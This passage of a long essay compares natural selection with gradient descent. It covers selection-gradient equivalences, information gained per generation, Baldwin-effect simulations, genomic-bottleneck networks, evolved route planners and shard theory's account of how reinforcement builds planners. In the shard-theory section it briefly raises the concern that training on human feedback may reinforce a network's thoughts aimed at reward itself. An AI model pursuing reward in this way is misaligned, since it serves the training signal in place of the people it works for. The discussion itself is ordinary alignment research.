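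They also argue that algorithms shouldn't blend successful changes, because these often point in unrelated directions. This can't hold in the small-step limit of their theorem, where the effects of changes add. If two tiny changes each reduce the error, making both reduces it more than making either alone. The objection applies when steps are large enough for the changes to interfere, as with A and its missing partner.

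### What equal averages leave out

These results are weaker than the word "equivalence" suggests. When mutations have no preferred direction, only the gradient distinguishes one direction from another, so almost any method that compares nearby scores will follow it on average. Frank's law is even broader. The slopes in the Price equation become ordinary gradients as the variation in a population shrinks, but Frank presents the law as a way of dividing up change, and it does not predict whether two processes that fit it will build similar minds.

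Noise is the most obvious difference. In the strict version of Whitelam and colleagues' procedure, the average step moves σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ, downhill and about 61σ randomly across all 7,489 parameters, roughly 150 times as far. Over many steps, the downhill movement accumulates while the random movement partly cancels. If the gradient stayed constant, the two would become equal after πn steps in a network with n parameters, which is about 23,500 steps here and 3 billion for a network with a billion parameters. One backward pass computes the whole downhill direction. Random movement does little damage if the mutations are small enough, but this also makes learning slow.

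SGD is also noisy, but its noise depends on what the network has learned and on the structure of the data, unlike the noise in these models of selection. Suppose two weights take part in the same rule, so that every training example pushes both up or both down. An unusual batch then moves them together, whereas independent mutations are as likely to move them in opposite directions as in the same direction. Even if SGD and selection take the same average step, this difference in noise may lead them to different solutions.

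A fixed fitness function also excludes much of real evolution. A gene that leads its carriers to have more daughters has an advantage when females are scarce, but loses it as females become common. Variants of such a gene can coexist without any one replacing the others. Predators and prey also change each other's fitness, and a population can split into separate species. In machine learning, the closest match is probably training a system against copies of itself, which can also use gradients.

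Large mutations allow lucky jumps that small gradient steps can't make. Whitelam and colleagues found that with larger mutations, the procedure stops following gradient descent but can still learn, until the mutations become too large for it to learn in a reasonable time.

### Bits per generation

Information theory offers another way to compare the two processes. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, a LessWrong post by Yudkowsky, sets out an old argument that selection is extremely slow. If two parents have 16 children and two survive, selection has kept one in eight, which is 3 bits of information. All the genes in the population would have to share those few bits.

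The argument leaves out the effect of recombination. In a simple model, a genome has G settings, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. Every generation the population doubles, and the fitter half survives. If only mutation creates new variation, the population gains roughly 1 bit of information per generation. Mutation is an inefficient source of variation because, once most settings are good, most mutations reduce fitness.

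Recombination creates variation without lowering the average number of good settings. Some children inherit more of their parents' good settings than others, with a spread proportional to √G. Selection keeps the half with the most good settings, so the population gains on the order of √G bits per generation. With G = 10,000 and half the settings good, it gains about 31 good settings in one generation. With G = 1,000, it goes from half good to nearly perfect in about 80 generations. Mutation alone would take at least 1,000 generations, even at the best possible mutation rate.

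These figures assume that effects add, that genes mix freely and that the population is large. In a small population, some bad settings become universal by chance, and recombination can't restore the lost good versions. But a simulation with recombination didn't match the speed limit, according to the addendum to Yudkowsky's post. When another LessWrong user, Wei Dai, rewrote the program, the information that selection could maintain scaled with the inverse square of the mutation rate. If that result holds generally, the entire human genome could be meaningful, and the "handful of bits per generation" in the If Anyone Builds It supplement could be far too low for a sexual species.

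In *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) built on work by Motoo Kimura, David MacKay and others to derive a more general limit. They measured information by how far selection shifts the probabilities of evolutionary outcomes from their values without selection. If selection fixes n DNA letters completely, it has accumulated 2n bits, because each letter is one of four. Weak preferences among letters at many positions can add up to the same amount.

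In one generation, a population can gain at most kN times a measure of its variation in fitness, where N is the population size and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. When selection is weak, the measure is about V/(2 ln 2) bits, where V is the variance in relative fitness. A sexual population of 10,000 with V = 0.1 could gain at most about 1,400 bits per generation, and real populations may gain far less.

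Selection on a single new variant gains much less information. With s = 0.01 in a population of 10,000, selection raises the variant's chance of taking over from 0.01% to about 2%, a gain of only 0.12 bits by Hledík and colleagues' formula. Making the takeover certain would gain 13.3 bits but would require much more variation in fitness per bit, because strong selection mostly changes how fast a variant spreads rather than whether it does.

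In their simulation with 1,000 genes, weak selection (s = 0.01 for every gene) maintained 88 bits in a population of just 40 individuals. Each gene contributed about 0.088 bits, which means that its better version was present only about two-thirds of the time. Without selection, an individual would be expected to have about 500 of the better versions, and having 670 by chance would be extremely unlikely. The variance in fitness was 0.0017, a standard deviation of about 4%. In a similar simulation with 10,000 genes, populations without recombination maintained less information for the same variation in fitness. Very strong selection also reduced efficiency, because it removed useful variants carried by otherwise unfit individuals.

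Backpropagation in a network with a billion weights computes a billion numbers per step, but those numbers aren't a billion independent facts. In the three-weight network of the opening example, the gradient was (−1, 0.5, −2). Each entry is the output error, −1, multiplied by a factor (1, −0.5 or 2) that comes from the inputs and the existing weights. The target was the only new fact about what the network should output, and backpropagation computed what it implied for each weight.

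The information available to a gradient step therefore depends on the data. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so each new token in a text can supply at most 17 bits, and usually supplies only a few once the model predicts well. A batch of 4 million tokens might still supply around 10 million bits, though much of that repeats earlier batches. With outcome reward, 1,000 attempts marked right or wrong supply at most 1,000 bits, however many weights the network has. That is below the 1,400-bit ceiling for the sexual population, although the first figure measures the information available from the marks and the second measures the information the population gains. So a gradient step can assign credit to every parameter even when the data supply little information.

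### Rules too rare to credit

For small effects that add up, scoring organisms and correcting parameters differ mostly in efficiency, but a large enough difference in efficiency can change what a process builds. Suppose an innate rule is useful in only one life in 1,000, where it raises the number of offspring by 5%. Its average advantage, s, is 0.00005. In a population of 10,000, the population size times s is 0.5, so chance largely decides whether the rule spreads. In a population of 10 million, the product is 500, and selection can favour the rule quite reliably.

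Gradient descent has no comparable threshold. A rare rule's small corrections add up over training if the other examples don't change its weights, as with the private weights in the batch of 100.

This gives some support to the idea that sparse selection favours general machinery. Geneticists often estimate that human ancestors had an effective population of around 10,000 for long periods, small enough for drift to outweigh selection on many narrow innate rules. But by the same argument, species with enormous populations, such as many insects, should be able to accumulate narrow rules under an equally sparse score. Removing narrow rules also doesn't build a planner, as in the toy model.

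One difference in kind remains. Recombination tests a gene alongside many different sets of other genes, while a gradient tests a weight only in the one network that contains it. Engineers can imitate these changing combinations with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Kucharavy and colleagues trained digit-recognition networks on eight of the ten digits, some with dropout, wider layers and smaller batches. In this small test, those networks handled corrupted images better, but they didn't generalize better to the two new digits or learn them faster once their head start on the old digits was accounted for.

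Frank (2026), in *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*, proposes instead that generality comes from the number of adjustable parts. In machine learning, a network's errors on new cases often fall as it grows, rise when it has just enough parameters to memorise its training data, and then fall again as it grows further. Frank applies this pattern to the networks of genes that regulate cells, and predicts that yeast should generalize better than bacteria, and multicellular organisms better than yeast. This is nearly the opposite of the genomic bottleneck argument, in which generality comes from a small description.

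Frank offers no new data for the prediction, and part of the theory behind it comes from networks trained with gradients. The small-mutation results make it more plausible that selection also tends toward simple solutions, as gradient training does, but they don't establish this for real populations with drift, linked genes and changing rivals. Frank's examples of generalization are also modest. In one, an animal recognises snakes in general instead of one rattlesnake's outline, which it could do with a good contextual heuristic and no planning.

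## Simulated evolution of learning, and networks grown from a small genome

Selection can credit a gene only if it affects reproduction, on average, across the bodies that carry it. If a brain circuit does nothing until every connection is right, an animal with 19 correct connections out of 20 leaves no more offspring than an animal with none. In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, Hinton and Nowlan (1987) simulated a problem like this and found that a population could solve it if its members could learn. They were testing an idea the psychologist James Mark Baldwin published in 1896, now called the Baldwin effect. Animals that learn a useful behaviour reproduce more, so selection favours genes that make the behaviour easier to learn, and after many generations it may become innate, even though nothing an animal learns passes into its genes.

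### Twenty connections and one right answer

Each simulated organism has a network with 20 possible connections and one gene for each. Version 1 of a gene makes the connection present, version 0 makes it absent, and version "?" lets the organism switch it on or off during its life. Only one of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible networks is useful. We can take it to be the one with all 20 connections present, so a 0 is always a mistake.

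Harvey (1993), in *The Puzzle of the Persistent Question Marks*, rebuilt the simulation and set out its numbers. There are 1,000 organisms, and at the start a quarter of the genes are 1, a quarter are 0 and half are "?". Each organism gets up to 1,000 trials, and on each trial it sets all its switches at random. If it finds the right network on trial i, it stops there. Its fitness is

F = 1 + 19 × (1000 − i)/1000.

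An organism born with the right network scores 20, one that finds it on trial 500 scores 10.5, and one that never finds it scores 1. Higher-scoring organisms are more likely to become parents. Each child takes the first part of its gene list from one parent and the rest from the other.

Without learning, one genotype has a fitness of 20 and all the others have a fitness of 1, so selection cannot favor any genotype over another until the right one appears by chance. If every gene had an even chance of being right, about one in 1,000 random populations of 1,000 organisms would contain the right genotype. In the actual starting population, only a quarter of the genes are 1, so each organism's chance of having the right genotype is 0.25²⁰, or about one in a trillion.

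A learner can succeed if its genome has no 0s. The chance of that is 0.75²⁰, or 0.32%, so about three of the first 1,000 organisms can succeed. A typical one of these has 13 question marks and an 11% chance of guessing them all correctly within its lifetime. Across all possible numbers of question marks, the chance that at least one organism succeeds in the first generation is roughly 43%.

Learning also creates a gradient in fitness that selection can act on. The fitness values below come from Harvey, and the chances of success follow from the 1,000 trials.

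| Question marks (all other genes correct) | Chance of success in a lifetime | Expected fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1% | 1.01 |
| 16 | 1.5% | 1.14 |
| 12 | 22% | 3.14 |
| 10 | 62% | 7.87 |
| 8 | 98% | 15.23 |
| 4 | nearly 100% | 19.70 |
| 0 | 100% | 20.00 |

Replacing one question mark with a 1 now helps even while others remain. Going from 12 question marks to 11 raises expected fitness from 3.14 to 4.97, an advantage of 58%. But a single 0 reduces an organism's fitness to 1, however good its other genes are. According to *Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024), the 0s disappear by about generation 20, leaving roughly 55% of the genes as 1s and 45% as question marks.

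Twenty generations contain only 20,000 organisms, far fewer than the roughly one million possible networks, but those organisms can make up to 20 million guesses, about 19 for every possible network. Hinton and Nowlan acknowledged this, arguing that a learning trial can be almost as useful to evolution as a whole new organism and takes much less time and energy. The result depends on having enough trials. The average organism starts with ten question marks, which allow 1,024 combinations, and it gets 1,000 guesses. In *Phenotypic plasticity, the Baldwin effect, and the speeding up of evolution*, Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2015) calculated that with 30 genes and the same 1,000 trials, even an arbitrarily large population would need more than 1,000 generations.

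They also found a mistake in the original paper. Hinton and Nowlan reported that evolution never solved the problem without learning, and explained that mating would break up a complete genotype even if one appeared. But when a complete genotype mates with a random partner, the child has about a 1 in 19 chance of being complete too. An organism with a fitness of 20 mates often enough to have more than one complete child on average, so the genotype tends to spread. In simulations where half the genes started right and half wrong, the complete genotype took over a population of 1,000 non-learners in 17% of runs. With about 10,000 organisms, it almost always took over.

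In *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, Fontanari and Santos (2017) returned to the original starting frequencies and found that the complete genotype took over in 16.7% of runs with learning, and would have done so in about one run in 10 million without it. That comparison handicaps the non-learners, because half of their genes start as question marks, which are useless to them. Non-learners that start with an even mix of 1s and 0s do as well as the learners (17.2% against 16.7%), and when they succeed they take about 170 generations instead of 2,000. So learning isn't especially good at getting the answer into the genes. Its advantage is that most organisms find the right network within a few dozen generations, even though each has to learn part of it afresh.

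### Why the question marks stay

Hinton and Nowlan noticed that selection does little to replace the last few question marks, because a learner sets a few switches correctly within a handful of trials. In Harvey's figures, replacing the last one raises fitness by only 0.19%. In a population of 1,000 organisms, drift can easily outweigh an advantage that small.

Harvey found a second cause. The first successful organism has so many descendants that within ten generations, half or more of all the genes in the population typically come from it, so its question marks spread along with its 1s. In 20 runs, 6% to 20% of the genes were still question marks after 500 generations. In 19 of those runs, at least one of the 20 positions had no 1s left, so without mutation the population could never make that connection innate. Belew (1990), in *Evolution, Learning, and Culture*, had seen the question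 marks level off at around 30%. Harvey couldn't explain the original 45% and wondered whether the hand-drawn graph was only a rough indication.

Easier learning also weakens the selection pressure to replace it with innate connections. For 20 genes, Fontanari and Santos's formula gives a best lifetime of about 256 trials for making the whole network innate, well below 1,000. When they let organisms inherit different limits on the number of trials, selection favoured higher limits, which made learning easier. This is partly because the fitness formula counts guesses as a fraction of the limit, so an organism with a higher limit scores better for the same number of guesses.

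The simulation shows that one score per lifetime can select for the ability to learn, but it is much weaker evidence about planners. Its learner sets every switch at random, learns nothing from a failed trial and predicts nothing. Keesing and Stork (1990), in *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks*, objected that this was random search and "not learning per se". The organism must also be able to recognise the right network when it finds it, and Hinton and Nowlan acknowledged that this ability has to exist before the Baldwin effect can begin. The right network also never changes, so the simulation leaves out the varied world that the arguments about human evolution mostly relied on.

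Hinton and Nowlan also chose the problem because it was hard for evolution. They said the effect would be of little interest to biologists who think that real fitness landscapes already have good slopes. A gradient wouldn't have helped on this landscape, since changing one connection in a wrong network almost never changes the score. A network trained with outcome reward, starting from random guesses, would need about a million attempts to get its first success.

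Cooperation can also supply the missing slope. Houghton used it in place of learning, putting 1,024 organisms into random groups of four. A group succeeded if, for each of the 20 genes, at least one member had the correct version. The average number of correct genes rose quickly from 6 to 16, then slowly towards 20. A group whose members average 16 correct genes already succeeds 97% of the time, so the selection pressure fades near the end, as it does with question marks. Both simulations work because a partly correct genotype has some chance of a reward, which doesn't require the organism to be clever.

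### A network written in 2,000 numbers

Hinton and Nowlan gave every connection its own gene, but a large brain has too many connections for that. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, built networks whose "genome" was hundreds of times smaller than the list of connections. The genome is a small neural network. Each neuron in the large network has a binary label, loosely modelled on the molecules that mark real neurons. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the weight of the connection between them. Running it once for every pair of connected neurons produces all the large network's weights.

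The large network for recognising handwritten digits had 636,010 parameters. Shuvaev and colleagues started with random weights and ran 500 rounds of training. In each round, the large network trained on 10,000 images, and then the small network trained to reproduce the resulting weights. The small network could only reproduce them approximately, and its approximation became the large network's starting point for the next round.

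A small network with 1,973 parameters generated the weights of a network with 322 times as many. The large network classified 94% of new digits correctly before any training of its own, compared with 98% for full training without compression and 10% for random guessing. At 1,038-fold compression, accuracy before training was 79%. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights, accuracy fell to chance, so the small network had encoded where the weights belonged and not just their typical sizes.

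Results were similar on other tasks. A network for classifying colour photographs, compressed 92-fold, began at 76% accuracy, compared with 89% after full training. In the video game BeamRider, performance before further training was nearly perfect even at about 3,500-fold compression. The human genome requires far greater compression, but these results show that a short description can encode a large amount of innate skill.

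It is less clear whether compression makes the skill more general. On the photographs, the compressed networks started further along the same learning curve as random ones, but learned no faster. Shuvaev and colleagues had also hoped that a genome for digits would help a network learn to recognise clothes, but it made learning slightly slower, apparently because the network first had to unlearn the digits.

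Transfer from the photographs to pictures of house numbers went better. Starting from the photograph network cut training from about 20 passes through the data to one, and the compressed version worked as well as the full weights. When only the first layer came from the photograph network, the compressed version reached 50% accuracy in 3.2 passes, compared with 4.8 for a direct copy. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from scratch. Early layers usually detect edges and textures, which are useful for most pictures, while late layers are tied to particular categories. Compression preserved the useful early layers, and in one case improved them, but it didn't make the specialised late layers general.

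The most interesting result comes from HalfCheetah, a simulated animal rewarded for running forward. Ordinary training often produced odd solutions, such as tumbling or sliding upside down, but networks with mild, 4.9-fold compression ran normally. When the researchers raised gravity by 50%, the compressed networks did badly at first but recovered within several hundred attempts, much faster than uncompressed networks that had learned the odd gaits. A simple gait was easier to compress and also easier to adapt. This is a real but modest gain in generality, because the networks adapted to heavier gravity but not to a task other than running.

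In these experiments, compression mostly produced good starting behaviour, and sometimes reusable parts. None of it required sparse credit. Both the small and the large networks learned by gradient descent, and the trained weights fed back into the genome, which Shuvaev and colleagues describe as Lamarckian and biologically unrealistic. Each genome also had to work for only one task at a time, so there was no pressure to encode a good general learner. Perhaps the result would be different with a hundred tasks.

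### Evolving the starting point

Genetic algorithms usually evolve a network's weights directly, by scoring noisy copies. Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, liken this to an animal whose brain stops changing at birth. In their alternative, each network trains by gradient descent for a short "lifetime" before selection scores it. Its children inherit the weights it had before training, plus noise. Evolution therefore sets only the starting weights, and learning affects the next generation only by changing which networks reproduce. This is closer to how natural selection acts on brains, and it combines sparse feedback from selection between lifetimes with dense feedback from gradient descent within them.

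One task was to learn facts about plants and animals, such as that a canary can fly. Over 4,000 generations, the networks' performance before training did not improve, and if anything got slightly worse. But when Midler and Vazquez trained the networks to more than 99% accuracy, an evolved network needed 148 passes through the data, compared with 1,597 for an unevolved one. Selection had made the networks learn faster without giving them innate knowledge of the facts, which is roughly the reverse of what Shuvaev and colleagues found with compression.

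Evolution used 40 million passes to save 1,449, with 100 networks in each generation and 100 passes per lifetime. The combined method also failed on a pole-balancing task. Its networks kept the pole up for about five steps, no better than untrained ones, while ordinary gradient descent and an ordinary genetic algorithm both reached the full 1,000. Its networks' moves did agree with those of the successful networks more often than chance would predict, which Midler and Vazquez take as a sign of hidden learning.

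The journal eLife published the work in August 2026 as a reviewed preprint and called its evidence "incomplete". One reviewer asked how much selection contributed, since the study had no comparison in which a network trains briefly, receives noise and trains again without selection. Another pointed to earlier work with nearly the same method, and suspected that the evolved starting point merely spreads all the items apart inside the network, which would make them easy to tell apart later. That would help with this task without improving learning in general. Midler and Vazquez can't rule that out, because they evolved and tested the networks on the same task. A genomic bottleneck also can't explain the fast learning, because the children inherited every weight.

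### Bridges, stones and a map that plans

None of these networks had to plan. The simulated animals in *Neuroevolution of Agents Capable of Reactive and Deliberative Behaviours* (Robinson, Ellis and Channon, 2007) came closer. Each animal lives on a 20-by-20 grid, with a river between it and a reward. Stepping into the river or onto a trap kills it. To cross, it has to collect stones one at a time and drop them into the water to make a bridge. It scores only for reaching the reward, not for picking up stones or building part of a bridge.

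Evolution shaped a small decision network with four hidden neurons. The network takes as input what the animal is standing on and whether it is carrying a stone. It then sets whether each type of object attracts the animal, repels it or has no effect, and whether the animal picks up or drops a stone. The researchers built a second network by hand to turn these outputs into movement. It has one neuron for each square. Activity spreads from attractive squares to their neighbours, weakening with distance, and the animal steps to the neighbouring square with the highest activity. This closely resembles the maze search that marks squares step by step, but it starts from the goal.

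With a river two squares wide, the whole population scored zero, so evolution was searching blindly, as in Hinton and Nowlan's problem without learning. Robinson and colleagues therefore added two easier maps, one with a finished bridge and one with a river a single square wide. On average, evolution took 5,700 small contests between animals to solve the map with the bridge and about 99,000 to solve the harder ones, with the 15 runs ranging from 13,000 to 437,750.

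The successful animals went to a stone when they had none and headed for the reward when carrying one, dropping the stone when they reached water. In one test, the researchers moved a wall of traps in front of a half-built bridge, and the animal immediately began building in another direction. The hand-built part of the system, a planner, worked out the new route. Evolution produced a short set of contextual heuristics for choosing the planner's destination.

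In *Evolving Robust, Deliberate Motion Planning With a Shallow Convolutional Neural Network*, Jolley and Channon (2018) let the route planner evolve too. They replaced the hand-written spreading rule with a filter of nine weights, which computes each square's new activity from its old activity and that of its eight neighbours. The system applies the same filter to every square, 50 times per move. When the decision network had already evolved, a working filter emerged in all 100 runs, after about 850 generations on average. On 10,000 new maps with a river three squares wide, these animals succeeded 98.97% of the time, compared with 99.96% for the hand-built planner.

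In this experiment, selection on whole individuals found the weights for a search procedure that works on new maps. The result also fits the idea that search can be very compact, since nine weights were enough for all 400 squares. But Jolley and Channon had supplied the features that make such a short description possible, namely a complete map, one rule shared by every square, and a loop that repeats the rule. They didn't train the same filter with gradients, so the experiment can't show whether the sparse score helped. The resulting planner is also narrow, since it only finds routes on a grid.

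Evolving both parts together, 53 weights in all, succeeded in only 44 of the 100 runs. Good decisions and a good route planner are each useful only when the other part works, so neither part gets much feedback at first. Animals from the successful runs reached the reward on 96.72% of the new maps. Among the animals that did best on those maps, those with evolved planners typically took slightly fewer steps than those with the hand-built planner.

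*Evolutionary Agent Based Models via Principled Simplification* lists later versions of the task that added imitation, social learning and a three-dimensional world. In three dimensions the animals also have to control their joints, and only 65% of the population managed the hardest behaviour even with the hand-built planner. Jolley and Channon expected that evolution might have difficulty getting started there if the planner had to evolve too.

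## Shard theory's example of a child learning to get juice

The animals in the river-crossing experiments learned nothing during their lives, so their planning had to come from evolution or from the researchers. A human baby could develop a planner through its constant learning. AI alignment researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner described how this might happen in their 2022 essay on shard theory, using the example of a baby who likes juice.

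### From a taste of sugar to a plan

Pope and Turner make three assumptions about the brain. First, genes don't specify most of its circuits in detail, so these circuits start with largely random local connections and acquire their function through learning. Second, the brain learns to predict its own sensory inputs. Third, the brain does reinforcement learning. When simple innate reward circuits detect something like sugar on the tongue, they strengthen the brain activity that led up to it.

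At first the baby moves more or less at random. When some juice happens to reach its tongue, the reward strengthens whatever was active in its brain beforehand, including any link between seeing a juice pouch and reaching for it. After enough repetitions, the baby grabs any pouch it can see. This heuristic is contextual, so it does nothing when the pouch is behind the baby's back.

But by then, learning to predict has given the baby a rough model of the room, which includes the pouch even when it is out of view. If the baby turns round, finds the juice and drinks it, the reward strengthens a link between the model's record of the pouch and turning round. Reaching the juice by a longer route requires small planning rules, such as moving a chair before climbing on it, or abandoning a movement whose predicted result contains no juice. These rules also help the child to reach toys and find its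 parents, so many kinds of reward strengthen them. Eventually the child has a planner that it can use for any of these goals.

A shard is a set of context-dependent influences on decisions that developed from similar past reinforcement. The juice shard includes the grabbing rule, the turning rule and a tendency to favour plans that end in juice. Pope and Turner call this last influence "bidding". Suppose a child is playing in the garden and the juice is in the kitchen. The bids below are invented, and adding them up is a simplification, because shard theory has no agreed formula for combining them.

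| Plan | Juice shard | Play shard | Total | Total with the juice shard inactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch juice and stay in the kitchen | 5 | −1 | 4 | −1 |
| Keep playing in the garden | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Fetch juice and bring it back outside | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |

If the child has just heard the fridge open, bringing juice outside has the highest total. If nothing has brought juice to mind, the child keeps playing. The planner is the same in both cases, but different shards influence its choice. So shard theory predicts that reinforcement will produce a creature that plans, with contextual values that come to use its planner.

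In *Shard Theory: An Overview*, David Udell (2022) describes the smallest shards as little more than triggered sequences of behaviour, but thinks large ones can become quite intelligent and can be modelled as negotiating with each other. For example, someone might turn down a place at a prestigious law school because it would strengthen an egotistical streak they dislike. In Udell's account, the person's other shards are blocking a path that would reinforce the egotistical one. If the shards negotiated perfectly, the person would choose like an agent with a single consistent ranking of outcomes.

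Each stage in the juice story brings the baby more juice before the next one exists, so the baby can reach general planning through a series of useful steps. In the toy model of Hubinger and colleagues, by contrast, a large fixed requirement could stop an outer process from ever building search. The last step in the juice story, from a few small checks to a planner that works for any goal, is the one with the least detail. *Social agency* rejects the whole progression from reflexes to heuristics to a general planner, and argues that people learn planning socially. If so, the human planner would still come from lifetime learning, but the baby would have copied much of it from other people, and the example would no longer show that reinforcement can build a planner from scratch.

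The lamprey, an eel-like fish with an ancient type of brain, offers some support for the bidding part of shard theory. Separate regions of its brain control behaviours such as tracking prey, attaching to a rock and fleeing. A group of structures called the basal ganglia suppresses all these behaviours. One of the structures, the striatum, receives a signal from each region and selects the strongest, and the basal ganglia then release the corresponding behaviour. But these behaviours may well be innate, so the lamprey is evidence for competition between behaviours and not for how shards are supposed to form.

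*Shard Theory – is it true for humans?* compares the theory with psychology and neuroscience, and finds that its emphasis on context resembles conditioning but that it neglects top-down influences on learning. For example, a child who hears that the juice has gone off may avoid it without having tasted bad juice. Udell admits a similar gap, which is that adults get better at working out which of their past actions were mistakes, sometimes long afterwards, but a simple innate reward circuit has no access to this understanding.

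### What reward strengthens in a network

Pope and Turner apply the same reasoning to neural networks. Turner argues that reward strengthens the computations that were involved in a success, and that this need not make reward the network's goal. If a person trains a robot by pressing a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin, the computations active at the time are mostly about rubbish and bins, so training strengthens those.

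A robot with two weights shows the mechanism. Let its tendency to pick up rubbish be s = u·x + v·z, where x is 1 when it detects rubbish and z is 1 when it represents a coming reward. It picks up the rubbish with probability p, which is 0.5 when s is 0 and rises with s. (The usual formula is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ).) After it picks up rubbish and receives a reward R, the standard policy-gradient update with step size η is

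Δu = η·R·(1 − p)·x and Δv = η·R·(1 − p)·z.

If both weights start at 0, R = 1 and η = 0.1, a success with x = 1 and z = 0 raises u to 0.05. However many times this happens, v stays at 0 because its input, z, is always 0.

The argument depends on z being 0 early in training. Before reinforcement learning, a modern language model has already been trained on a great deal of text, some of it about rewards and how developers train AI. Turner wrote in 2025 that he had not understood this in 2022, and that training on human feedback may well reinforce thoughts about reward. He also accepted from the start that training on a varied set of tasks could do the same. Solving a maze and writing a sonnet have little in common, but a computation that aims at reward could be active in both, and success at either task would then strengthen it.

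A planning routine that compares possible actions also receives corrections from both mazes and sonnets if it helps with both, like the shared weight in the batch of 100 examples. But the zero problem also applies, because reward can't strengthen planning that never occurs. In shard theory, early heuristics and the learned model of the world supply the first pieces of a planner. Udell thinks reward alone is too sparse to train a network with random starting weights to do much in a complex environment, and expects the most intelligent systems to need a separate process that learns by prediction. So even in shard theory, much of the detailed feedback that leads to a planner would come from prediction errors rather than rewards.

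### A billion updates in one generation

Pope has written several essays against comparing AI training to human evolution. In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022), he argued that evolution provides very little usable evidence about advanced AI, and that how people learn within their lifetimes is much more informative. In an interview with Pope, the podcast AXRP (2023) introduced shard theory as a perspective that focuses on what AI training and human lifetime learning have in common.

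In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope distinguishes two levels. At the lower level, animals learn throughout their lives, but what they learn is lost when they die. At the upper level, differences in reproduction slightly change how common different genes are. The upper level can change only what animals learn with, such as the brain's growth, learning rules and reward circuits.

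The brain updates far more often than evolution does. Pope estimates about 1.2 billion brain updates for each step of evolution, assuming two updates a second over 20 years, a rate Pope considers conservative. If we count only 16 waking hours a day and allow one update every ten seconds, the total is still about 42 million.

This counts updates rather than information, and one step of evolution draws on the lives of a whole population. But even if a step of evolution contained a thousand times as much information as a brain update, lifetime learning would still take in over a million times as much per generation. Pope also uses the estimate to explain why human abilities grew so fast once culture appeared. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn passes to the next generation, culture still advances about 100,000 times faster than genes do.

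Byrnes draws a similar parallel with AI in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). He compares the genome to the code that programmers write for training a network, lifetime learning to the training, and an adult's thinking to the trained network. Evolution then corresponds to the programmers rather than to gradient descent.

This is a problem for both sides of the debate about sparse and dense credit. If Pope and Turner are right, the human planner, the main example for sparse selection, formed through feedback that arrived many times a minute. Supporters of sparse selection can reply that evolution built the general learner, which is impressive enough. But shard theory's own example also counts against the view that dense credit produces only bundles of heuristics, because in it frequent reinforcement produces a general planner.

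Machine learning has few good comparisons for such a lopsided arrangement. In one well-known method, an outer loop looks for starting weights from which an inner loop can learn quickly. According to Pope, its inner loop used 10 to 40 times as much computation as the outer one, far below a factor of a billion, and later researchers got about the same performance after removing nearly all of the inner loop's work. Midler and Vazquez's evolved networks went further, with 100 passes through the data per lifetime, but were still far below the ratio in human evolution.

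The division into two levels may also be too simple. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that evolutionary dynamics could plausibly operate inside the brain during an individual's life. If patterns of brain activity vary, copy themselves and compete, then lifetime learning would be partly a very fast kind of selection.

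### Heritable values and innate machinery

*The heritability of human values* (2022), by the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller, is the most detailed critique of shard theory's account of human development. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait within a population that is associated with genetic differences. A large review of twin studies found that it averaged 49% across 17,804 traits. Political values are about 40% heritable, and Miller lists similar findings for religious, moral and economic values. The heritability of many traits also rises with age. For intelligence, it rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood. Miller argued that heritability should instead fall with age if the brain started out mostly blank and experience filled it in.

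Byrnes accepts the twin studies but sees no conflict. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* (2023), he argues that people are born with different reward functions, so different things feel good to them. As they change jobs, friends and cities, they try many ways of living and settle into those that suit their rewards. Learning would then make identical twins more alike as they age. Parents have less influence because their praise is occasional and poorly aimed. Byrnes imagines a child who gets an inner reward from defiant thoughts 3,000 times a day but praise from their parents only a few times.

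In reply to Miller, Pope guessed that genes explain about half of the variation in a typical trait, including values. Pope sees shard theory as an account of how genes influence values, one that rules out only extreme genetic determinism. The concept of death, for example, will involve different neurons in different people, so genes can't directly connect those neurons to a fear circuit. Miller's essay had already objected that evolution doesn't need to find the neurons, because selection preserves the brain variants that work, as it did with the spine and the eye. Pope answered that genes clearly do shape values, and that the open question is how they do so when they can't make such connections directly.

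Twin studies estimate heritability, which measures only differences between people. They may show why one person plans better than another, but they can't show whether planning itself, which nearly everyone can do, is innate or learned. Similarly, the number of fingers can have a low heritability even though genes build the hand, because nearly everyone is born with ten and many of the exceptions come from accidents.

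A better question is what the learner contains before it learns anything. Byrnes thinks the large-scale wiring of the cortex is mostly or entirely innate, and compares it to an image-recognition network whose designers arrange the layers in advance but start the weights at random. He also disagrees with Pope and Turner's description of the reward circuitry as "crude". He estimates that describing the circuitry would take thousands of lines of simplified code, while describing everything an adult likes and wants would take millions or billions.

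The learning algorithm that Byrnes describes in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* builds a predictive model of the world and takes "foresighted actions" that tend to bring reward. Some ability to plan, in the sense of choosing actions by their predicted results, is therefore innate. When a person considers taking cocaine, for example, the thought includes a prediction of what will follow, and the brain evaluates the thought as appealing or aversive. But Byrnes doesn't think reasoning needs special innate machinery, because a learner can acquire a chain of reasoning the same way it learns a sequence of movements.

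This gives evolution more credit than the juice story does, and it is compatible with a small genome. Jolley and Channon's evolved route planner needed only nine weights because it applied the same rule to every square, and a genome could specify a similarly compact rule for the cortex. Pope's point about the concept of death is a good argument against detailed innate goals, but not against innate machinery that works on whatever concepts a person learns.

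The human planner is probably partly innate and partly learned, but the proportions are unknown. The more of it that is innate, the better the example supports sparse selection.

### Mowshowitz and Pope on what the human case proves

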